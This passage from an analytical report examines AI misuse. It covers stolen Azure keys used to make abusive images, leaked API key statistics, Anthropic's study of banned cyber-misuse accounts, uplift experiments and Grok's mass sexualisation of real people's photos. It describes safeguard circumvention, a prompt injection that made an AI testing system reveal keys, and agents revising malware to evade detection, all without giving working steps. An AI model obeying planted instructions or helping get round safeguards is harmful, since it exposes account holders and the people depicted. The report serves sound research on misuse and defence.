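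Providers could intrude less by monitoring only metadata or by limiting who may read conversations, as Anthropic did with Clio, but neither would remove the conflict between monitoring and privacy. Anthropic argues that it must keep some data to provide safe access to its most capable biology tools, while a hospital or law firm may want a provider to keep none. Data-protection and liability law also complicate the provider's choice.

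Monitoring may discourage legitimate work, because people may avoid a useful service if they expect to look suspicious. A historian of extremism, a journalist sorting photographs of a protest and a scientist who studies toxins have good reasons to send alarming material. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody in this debate seems to have measured how many users monitoring deters.

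The US agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, then to subtly alter the answers they give when they suspect distillation. Altering answers would make mistakes harder to correct. A start-up that moves a finished product from another provider might reach its limit on the first day. If the provider banned it by mistake, the start-up could complain, but if the provider quietly gave it worse answers, its developers might spend weeks searching for a fault in their own code.

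**Misuse spread across accounts and providers.** Providers monitor accounts, but an account doesn't always correspond to a single person or organisation. One organisation may hold thousands of accounts, as in the distillation cases. An account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller and carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its overall usage pattern didn't match that of any one of them.

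When an operation uses several providers, each sees only part of it. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. Misuse may also move to providers with weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model because its staff judged that those two had weaker safeguards.

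The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore want model companies, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they know. This would make it easier to recognise a campaign spread across several companies' services, but it could also spread errors. If other providers treated one company's alerts as proof, each of the 999 innocent customers in the earlier example could lose access to several services at once. Companies could reduce that risk by sharing the evidence behind an alert and checking it against their own records before they act.

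## Stolen keys and resold access to Microsoft's image generator

A provider that monitors accounts can blame the wrong person when somebody has stolen an account's API key. Microsoft faced this problem in July 2024, when it found people using keys stolen from its customers to make sexual images of celebrities. They were using the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's cloud division sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Microsoft named the group Storm-2139 and sued its members that December.

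Azure OpenAI was a limited-access service for customers Microsoft deemed eligible, so self-service access doesn't explain this case well. Someone with a stolen key bypasses any check made at sign-up. The account holders, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, were paying for a service that strangers were using.

### The scheme as Microsoft describes it

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) gives the fullest account, but it contains one side's allegations. It describes a program with a simple interface, in which the user typed a description of a picture and chose a few settings, and a relay that forwarded the request to Microsoft with a stolen key and returned the result. According to the complaint, the software also helped users get around Microsoft's safeguards.

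Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into three roles.

| Role | Alleged activity | People Microsoft identified |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Built the tools | Ricky Yuen (Hong Kong) and an unnamed person in the US |
| Providers | Adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often with several levels of service and payment | Arian Yadegarnia (Iran), Alan Krysiak (UK), Phát Phùng Tấn (Vietnam) and others it did not name |
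| Users | Made the images | Known only by aliases or countries |

The roles overlap. Microsoft lists Yadegarnia as a provider, but the complaint also says he controlled the code of the image program.

According to the complaint, the group's program let less skilled people exploit stolen keys without writing any code, and the sellers added detailed instructions. Because this ease of use came from the group, Microsoft could not have removed it by making its own web pages harder to use. The case fits the idea that lower skill requirements bring in more misusers, but the evidence is limited because Microsoft described the tool's design and did not measure the buyers' abilities. Some buyers were also more than casual users, as investigators say in a May 2025 Microsoft feature that users shared techniques and entered thousands of prompts meant to defeat the safeguards.

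It is also uncertain how much stolen access to DALL·E helped the people who used it, because open-weight image generators were already available in 2024. It probably made more difference to people who lacked the hardware or patience to set one up.

Three of the seven users in the complaint apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules. They may have just wanted a service they didn't have to pay for. A filter for harmful content would not catch such users, but their use still costs the account holder money.

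An Azure key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, too long to realistically guess, so a thief has to find a copy. Microsoft's accounts of how the thieves did this differ slightly. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Microsoft's first public statement on the case, that the group had collected exposed credentials from public websites. In the later complaint, Microsoft says that it doesn't know exactly how the defendants obtained all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in stolen data. Some customers may therefore have published their keys by accident, while others may have lost them in a break-in.

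### The lawsuit and its outcome

Microsoft filed the lawsuit in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Filings made public on 10 January showed that a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft says the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. Such orders protect a plaintiff while a case continues but don't settle whether the allegations are true.

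The seizure seems to have unsettled the group. Microsoft says that members began to blame one another, and that some posted personal details of the company's lawyers online. The lawyers also received emails accusing various people. One anonymous sender described a relay with more than 3,500 users and suggested that the thefts from Azure might total millions of dollars. Neither figure is well sourced, but the seven users in the complaint may be a small part of the total.

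Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people. In February 2025 it named Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Yuen and Tấn as defendants. It withheld the identities of two people in the US and dropped its claims against one of them, at least temporarily, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. By May it was referring other people to law enforcement and put the number of users at ten.

The complaint alleges thousands of harmful images and at least 2,500 deliberate acts of circumvention. Under the copyright law that Microsoft cites, damages range from $200 to $2,500 per act, so damages for 2,500 acts would total between $500,000 and $6.25 million. The complaint also alleges that the defendants drained customers' balances, but gives no amount.

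*Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its cases up to June 2026, mentions the seizure in its entry on Storm-2139 but no arrests and no final outcome, such as a judgment or conviction, although entries on other cases mention arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. Microsoft also writes that it cut off Storm-2139's revenue, but gives no figures. According to the complaint, replacing the stolen keys stopped their use around September 2024, but the defendants continued the scheme until at least January 2025.

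### Stolen keys in 2026

Criminals now use stolen keys to attack organisations as well as to generate images. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands payment, taking AI keys during their break-ins. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In a separate campaign against European political parties and media, a hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month.

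Anthropic notes that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the victim's expense. The key also hides the thief, because the provider's records attribute the activity to the legitimate owner. Some thieves search for keys on a large scale. One suspected ShinyHunters associate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys and passwords that developers had left inside.

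The resale business has also continued. Fraudulent resellers switch to a new stolen key when the old one reaches its usage limit. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole the buyers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they show that the problem persists but not how common it is.

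### How often developers expose keys

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, publishes the most detailed counts of them. It searches public commits on GitHub (saved changes to a project's code) for "secrets", which include passwords and API keys. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 28.6 million new secrets in 2025, of which 1,275,105, or about 4%, were for AI services.

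| GitHub activity in 2025 | Increase over 2024 |
|---|---|
| Public commits | 43% |
| Active developers | 33% |
| Leaked secrets of all kinds | 34% |
| Leaked secrets for AI services | 81% |

GitGuardian (2026) says in its press release that leaks are growing faster than the software ecosystem. Its figures since 2021 support this, but in 2025 leaks per developer hardly changed and leaks per commit fell by about 6%. The total rose that year mainly because more people were writing more code. Leaks of AI secrets rose by about 36% per developer, but this may be because developers were using AI services more.

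According to GitGuardian, 54% of active developers had made their first commit that year. Newcomers plausibly leak more keys, but showing this would require comparing their leaks with those of experienced developers. A summary of the report on the news site daily.dev says that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, about twice the usual 1.5%. The coding agent may be more likely to expose keys, or its users may more often build applications that need them.

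These counts don't reliably measure theft. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes that finding a secret doesn't show that it worked or that anyone abused it, and that the counts depend on what GitGuardian's software recognises and how it handles duplicates. For example, GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but the 34% increase in its latest report implies about 21.4 million for that year.

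A better way to measure the misuse of leaked keys would be to identify which ones still worked, then count how many of those had received requests from strangers. Providers have the records to do this, but neither Microsoft's filings nor Anthropic's report includes such a figure.

### What customers can do

The simplest precaution is to keep keys out of code. A developer can store the key in a separate protected file or a password vault and have the application read it at startup. A key inside a phone app is never safe, because anyone can download the app and take it apart. The app should instead send requests to the developer's own server, which adds the key and forwards them to the provider.

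This doesn't help if an intruder gets into the server. AI agents create another weakness, because they may follow instructions hidden in the material they read. Anthropic describes an attacker who planted such instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then revealed its keys for several providers. The attacker tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* evaluates a design in which a vault handles the credentials, so the language model never receives them.

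Short-lived credentials, which AWS recommends, limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. One that expires after an hour is useless to somebody who finds it in old code a week later. But malicious software on a developer's computer can steal each replacement as it appears, as some of the programs that Anthropic describes do. Login systems based on identity have the same weakness. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attackers who broke into Azure accounts with compromised "service principals", the identities that Azure gives to applications.

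Narrow permissions reduce what a thief can do with a stolen key. If a company uses Azure only to summarise documents, its key shouldn't be able to generate images. If each application has its own key, the company can also see which key has leaked and cancel it without stopping its other applications.

Customers can limit the financial damage with spending caps and alerts. Suppose a shop spends $20 a day on a hosted service, and a thief starts using its key to spend another $500 a day. After three weeks, the thief has cost the shop $10,500. An alert for any day above $50 could have revealed the theft on the first day, if the billing data was up to date and somebody read the message. A monthly cap of $1,000 would stop the spending on the second day even if nobody was watching, but it would also shut down the shop's own application. Customers should check whether they have a cap or an alert,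 because a "budget" on a cloud platform may only send warnings.

Caps do little to prevent harm to other people. At a hypothetical price of four cents per image, 5,000 abusive pictures would cost $200. A thief who spread them across five stolen keys would add $40 to each customer's bill, which a large company might never notice.

### What providers can do

Providers can arrange for automatic scanners to recognise their keys. GitHub's push protection tries to block a commit containing a secret before it becomes public. GitGuardian found that keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to slip through. A provider can make its keys easier to detect by starting each one with the same distinctive characters.

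Warning the owner of a leaked key often isn't enough. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million email alerts about leaks in 2025, yet 64% of the valid secrets leaked in 2022 were still unrevoked in 2026, according to daily.dev's summary. A provider that finds one of its keys in public can revoke it without waiting for the customer. This may break a working application, but the customer can restore it with a new key, whereas a thief could use the old one for weeks. Instant revocation is harder to justify when the only evidence is unusual activity, because that activity may be the customer's own.

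Revoking a stolen key also leaves any other stolen keys working. When Phillip Misner's security team at Microsoft cancelled the first stolen key in July 2024, more soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Intruders with enough access to a customer's account can also create new keys, so the provider and the customer need to look for those before they treat the theft as over.

Usage monitoring can reveal a theft when a customer's behaviour suddenly changes, but it is less reliable against a careful thief. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report rotated among several stolen keys, so the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

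A provider that detects abuse should consider that the account holder may be a victim. Microsoft says it emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse and, except in severe or repeated cases, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. That email may be the customer's first sign that a key has been stolen.

Microsoft could also change the default login method. Most Azure services use keys unless the customer chooses otherwise, although Microsoft advises customers to switch to its identity-based system for finished applications, or else to monitor who has access to their keys and replace them regularly. Making the identity system the default would complicate a beginner's first request. As a compromise, Microsoft could issue keys with a small spending limit for experiments and require the identity system above that limit. Beginners could still start within minutes, and anyone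 who found a key in a public project could spend only a few dollars with it.

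## What 832 banned Claude accounts show about skill and interface

Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 did not establish how skilled the buyers of stolen access were. Anthropic has tried to measure the skill of people who use Claude for computer attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It also compares the interfaces these people used, so it is relevant to whether easy access lets unskilled people do more harm and whether some routes to a model are riskier than others.

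### How Anthropic classified and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more than 832 accounts that year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to show what methods the person used.

The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods published by the non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK has 14 tactics, which are broad aims such as getting into a network or stealing data, and hundreds of more specific techniques. If somebody asked Claude for a program that copies a victim's files, then for help hiding it from antivirus software, the researchers would record this as writing malware, collecting data and concealing code.

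The 832 accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. That is about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an observation is apparently one technique recorded once for one account, rather than a single request to Claude.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three components.

| Component | Points | What it covers |
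|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection, and other intelligence about the person |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the request, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences |

Two details of the scoring affect the findings about access. Claude itself grades each person's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. For interface, the API and the coding agent Claude Code get the most points because people can use them to automate their actions.

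### Why the score adds its components

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so an account can still attract attention when one component is missing or unclear. The invented accounts below show the difference.

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
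|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner who accidentally creates a program that could spread between computers | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| A criminal with working malware and no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| A person with middling values for everything | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 3,375 |

Multiplication gives the first two accounts a score of zero and ranks the third as the most serious. Addition ranks the criminal first, which is more useful to a provider that wants to stop an attack before anyone gets hurt.

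The total score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account can reach a moderate score without harming anyone, and some of its points may come only from the interface. So a finding that 56% of accounts were at medium risk or above doesn't mean that 56% did serious damage.

### Does the interface matter?

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues compared people who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding agents, and found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk. They conclude that the interface does not affect how risky a person's actions are.

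The scoring complicates this conclusion. People who use the API or Claude Code get extra points for doing so, so if chat users reach the same totals, they must be gaining points elsewhere, perhaps for clearer intent or worse consequences. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score before testing how skill related to risk, because otherwise they would have been partly comparing skill with itself. They don't report doing the same for interface.

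A real difference could also have gone unnoticed because the groups were small. If 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, only about 166 didn't, and those include all the accounts that used only chat or only the API.

Even if the scores were exactly equal, one interface could attract far more misuse than another. The study compares banned accounts only with one another, and calculating the rate of misuse would require knowing how many people use each interface. The figures below are invented.

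| | Chat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Accounts banned for cyber misuse | 100 | 400 |
| Average risk score of banned accounts | 47 | 47 |
| Banned accounts per 100,000 users | 10 | 400 |

In this example, the banned accounts have the same average score on both interfaces, but users of the coding agent are 40 times as likely to be banned. The agent also accounts for 80% of the bans, as Claude Code does in the study. But if the agent had four million users, its ban rate would be 10 per 100,000, the same as for chat, and it would still account for 80% of the bans. Anthropic would have to count ordinary users of each interface to find out which case is closer to the truth.

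Detection may also skew the 80% figure. A coding agent usually sends the provider a record of the commands it runs and their results, while someone asking for advice in a chat may reveal little about what they do next. Because the study includes only well-documented accounts, it may overrepresent agent users.

### Does skill matter?

Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of the risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Skilled people tended to score somewhat higher, and with 832 accounts, this pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. But differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared is about 0.08).

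The most skilled people used only slightly more techniques than the least skilled, averaging about 20 compared with about 16, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

The way accounts entered the study could have weakened the correlation between skill and harm. Suppose investigators notice accounts that either make technically advanced requests or seem likely to cause serious harm. Unskilled attackers would then enter the sample only if they seemed likely to cause serious harm, while skilled attackers could enter even if they didn't. This would make skill and harm look less closely related in the sample than they are among all attackers. The most skilled attackers may also be missing because they avoid detection or run open-weight models on their own computers.

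Claude's grades are another source of uncertainty. An expert in a hurry may write careless prompts, and a beginner's coding agent may use tools that make the beginner look like an expert. Random errors of this kind would also weaken the correlation.

Guru and colleagues treat the score as a guide to uplift, but it doesn't measure what a person could have done without Claude. An expert who saved a week could get the same score as a beginner who did something they couldn't do before. Some of the help was probably available elsewhere. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which used 11 months of Anthropic's data, found that most AI-assisted malware work involved well-known techniques. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, notes that fewer than 2.5% of Verizon's observations involved less common techniques with few existing malware examples.

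The study gives only limited support to the Help Net Security headline *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. Guru and colleagues write that more people with low or medium skill used Claude during live attacks in the second half of the year, but they don't give a number. In the whole sample, 560 accounts used Claude to write malware and only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a network. They don't report how many of those 54 belonged to beginners.

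The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a state-sponsored group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its danger to the software that the group built around Claude Code, which let the agent carry out many stages of an attack with little supervision. Building such software takes skill, so expertise still mattered here. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that anyone could download similar software, so expertise may matter less in future.

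### The rise in medium-risk accounts

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators became better at finding serious attackers, the share would rise even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

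A small change in scores could also change the percentage a lot, because the line between low and medium risk seems to fall near the middle of the distribution. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in the average would explain the whole increase in the percentage. Some of that rise could have come from the interface points if more people used Claude Code by the second half. Newer models might also have earned more points for their ability to help, which would reflect a real increase in danger.

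The recorded techniques changed less. Searching for accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common, and automated data theft became 6.2% more common. Development of tools such as malware fell by 12%, and phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into a system, fell by 8.6%. This fits the claim that attackers were using Claude at later stages. But the most common techniques hardly changed, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves.

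Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. A selected subset of banned accounts can't show this, because its size depends on how many accounts Anthropic finds and documents.

All these results depend on Anthropic's judgement. It detected the accounts, chose the sample and designed the score, and its own model graded part of it. The company has an interest in showing that its investigators catch dangerous people, although evidence that criminals find Claude useful also makes it look bad. Outside researchers could test the trend more fairly by scoring a random sample of accounts from both halves of the period without knowing their dates. This would make the scoring more reliable, but the sample would still exclude the attackers Anthropic missed.

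### A ransomware seller and a Russian espionage group

The clearest low-skill case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A seller in the UK used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment. The seller had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Packages cost between $400 and $1,200, and the seller claimed they were for education and research.

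Anthropic writes that the seller seemed unable to build the complicated parts or fix problems without AI. If that is right, Claude enabled someone without the necessary skills to offer a working criminal product. Because the seller offered ready-made packages, buyers who lacked those skills could also get malware without ever using Claude. Anthropic banned the account and introduced new ways to detect people creating or modifying malware.

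The case is stronger evidence of ability than of harm. Anthropic documents advertisements and prices but doesn't identify any victims or count any sales. It also infers the seller's lack of skill from their requests, but people often ask an assistant to do things they could do themselves. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. This developer used the chat interface, the API and Claude Code, so the three don't attract entirely separate groups of people.

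At the other extreme, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including government ministries and companies that make drone parts. They stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

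This group already had custom tools and experience, so AI mostly made its work faster and less labour-intensive. Automated agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, revised it. Other agents helped set up deceptive websites and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operators intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

Anthropic concludes from its September cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The Russian group doesn't support that claim, because it was already sophisticated. Another operation involved two computing students, but one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The hacktivist who relied on stolen keys broke into at least 14 organisations. That case is a better example of one person doing work that once needed a team, but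 it doesn't show that the hacktivist was a beginner.

Anthropic also warns against treating automation as a measure of damage, since a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

### Google's November warning

Google sees different evidence of these attacks because it runs the Gemini models and also investigates break-ins through its security company, Mandiant. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* drew on both sources. Mandiant's investigations can show what happened on a victim's network, which Anthropic often can't see from an account's conversations with Claude.

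In the November edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several AI agents. *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026, The Hill) describes one use, in which the agents examine software updates to work out which flaw each one fixes, then build an attack for computers that haven't installed the update.

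Google says this happens without human involvement, but it is describing one task, not a whole criminal operation. The company puts the overall threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator. Anthropic similarly describes people who choose the targets and delegate much of the work.

Google and Anthropic also agree that most of the attackers' methods are familiar. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that attackers were exploiting unfixed flaws much faster and on a larger scale. This puts an organisation that takes a month to install updates at greater risk, even if attackers invent nothing new.

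Google's evidence about skill is less direct. In September, Townsend (2026) reported on the company's concern about attackers with fewer resources in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, but a group can have little money and plenty of expertise. Google also has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, since it used its November announcement to promote its own AI security products.

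### Independent tests of uplift

A controlled experiment can measure uplift from AI more directly than a study of banned accounts, because it includes people without access to it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned one from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants then attempted three simulated attacks, each with several tasks.

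AI made little clear difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with technical backgrounds. Novices may benefit more, but the effects were generally not statistically significant. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, for example, the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 22 points. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

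The novices gained most on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave the novices some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. With the same help outside the experiment, a person who would otherwise have given up might continue until they became dangerous.

The experiment ran between September 2025 and January 2026, and its results soon became outdated. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including the harder ones that human participants had failed after up to eight hours with a chatbot. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only a little, when a process got stuck.

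This is much stronger evidence than Anthropic's study provides that a beginner can now do what used to require an expert. It also suggests that the interface can matter a great deal, since an agent carries out steps that a chatbot can only explain. But Sperisen and colleagues changed both the model and the interface, so the improvement could have come from either. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give one group of novices a chatbot and another group an agent that runs the same model.

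The follow-up had other limits. RAND's researchers operated Claude Code themselves, and nobody was defending the simulated systems. One model used changes that another had left on a target, so not every solution started from an unmodified target.

Other tests support this. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%. Raising the budget required no particular technical skill from the operator, so money can partly replace expertise. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking contest in which about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. The gap in solve rates was largest among lower-ranked teams. However, teams weren't randomly assigned,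 and those that entered with an AI agent may have been more capable or committed.

Evidence from criminals' own discussions is less alarming. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled, while beginners got little use from them and preferred ready-made scripts. Newcomers also valued the friendships and sense of identity they gained by learning from other hackers, which a chatbot couldn't easily replace. AI had a greater effect on bot accounts, spam and some romance scams, which were already highly automated.

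These findings don't necessarily conflict with RAND's. An agent may be able to complete an attack for a beginner before many beginners have heard of the agent, managed to install it or found a way to profit from it. The forum study covers posts only up to the end of 2025, before the models in RAND's follow-up were available. It also excludes state hackers and serious organised crime, and people who use AI successfully may not discuss it on a forum. RAND's follow-up is therefore better evidence of what beginners could do by April 2026, while the forum study is better evidence of what ordinary cybercriminals were doing a few months earlier.

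### Responses to cyber misuse

If skill and interface are poor guides to danger, a provider shouldn't rely on them to decide which accounts to investigate. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic has adjusted its classifiers to look for techniques associated with high scores, and is developing ways to recognise attacks that an agent carries out over many steps. On its most capable models, it also immediately blocks some requests, such as those for ransomware, and sends work that could be for attack or defence through a verification programme.

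Refusals can slow beginners down, but they don't always stop them. In RAND's experiment, a model refused a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm by criminals.

Organisations that might be attacked can reduce their risk by installing security updates quickly, since Google and RAND expect attackers to use AI against known flaws. Aguirre and colleagues also recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to actual cyberattacks. Outside researchers could use it to check whether the accounts with high risk scores did the most damage.

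## Grok's image editor and sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. They needed only a photograph and one typed sentence, whereas someone who wants to attack a company with an AI agent still has to install the agent and choose a target. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed Grok and also owned X. It is now part of SpaceX.

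Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to somebody's photograph, mention that account and ask for the person to be "put in a bikini". Grok would then post the altered picture in the same public conversation, without anyone asking that person's permission.

### From a new feature to a flood

Grok could sexualise images of real people long before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind fake intimate images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would edit photos to remove women's clothes and post the results publicly on X. In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot.

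On 29 December, X offered its users a feature for altering real photos, according to an article on Newswav. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

| Date | Restriction | What people could still do |
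|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying subscribers can get images from Grok's account on X | Subscribers could undress people as before; others could use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own app and website |
| 14 January | Grok's account stops putting real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | The app and website still made sexual images |
| By 19 March | xAI limits image generation in the app and website to subscribers | Subscribers kept access |

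The first January restriction limited who could make requests but not what the images could show. Futurism pointed out that paying users could still make sexual images of strangers, and The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that even non-subscribers could still undress people in images. After the second restriction, which limited the permitted content, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

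Reuters also tested Grok and found it produced sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

xAI said little to reporters, and for a time answered their questions with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Early in January a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer knew. An X spokesperson told reporters that the company removes illegal content, suspends accounts permanently and works with the police, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal material will be treated like someone who uploads it. This places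 the blame on users. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, which doesn't contradict the counts below, because they include children in underwear or swimwear.

### How researchers reached three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. This is the best-known figure, but other researchers counted different things.

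| Who counted | Period | Material examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 random images | 65% sexualised, or 3.0 million |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics, a French non-profit | 25 December to 1 January | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire" |
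| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Images from Grok's account | 85% sexualised, about 6,700 an hour |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's calculation. Of the 20,000 sampled images, 12,995 were sexualised and 101 of those probably showed children. CCDH applied these shares to a total of about 4.6 million images, which gave estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images, 23,338 of them probably showing children. The method doesn't justify such precise figures, and each of its steps could introduce an error.

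Sampling error hardly affects the main figure. With 20,000 random images, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, each representing about 231 in the total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images.

CCDH used AI to help sort the pictures. It counted people as sexualised if they were in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so Musk's bikini picture would presumably qualify. Mistakes matter most for the count of sexualised children because that category is rare. If the software wrongly put one picture in 400 in that category and nobody corrected it, 50 of the 101 would be errors. The software could also have missed some children, since guessing age from a picture is difficult.

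Any error in the total causes a proportional error in the extrapolated estimates. Oh's figures imply about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, whereas the Times's total averages about 20,000 an hour, so the two probably didn't cover the same posts. The Times also applied a share measured from 1 to 7 January to the days before and after that week.

The Times's estimate of 1.8 million is lower than CCDH's three million mainly because the Times counted only women. CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, according to Newswav. Two teams using different software therefore reached similar results for women, which is good evidence that the number of sexualised images of women was well over a million.

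These counts are of finished images, so they don't show how many people made or appear in them, or who consented. Three million is not a count of victims, because some users asked for joke images of themselves or of willing friends, some images may show people who don't exist, and one person may appear in hundreds of images.

### Did easier access cause the surge?

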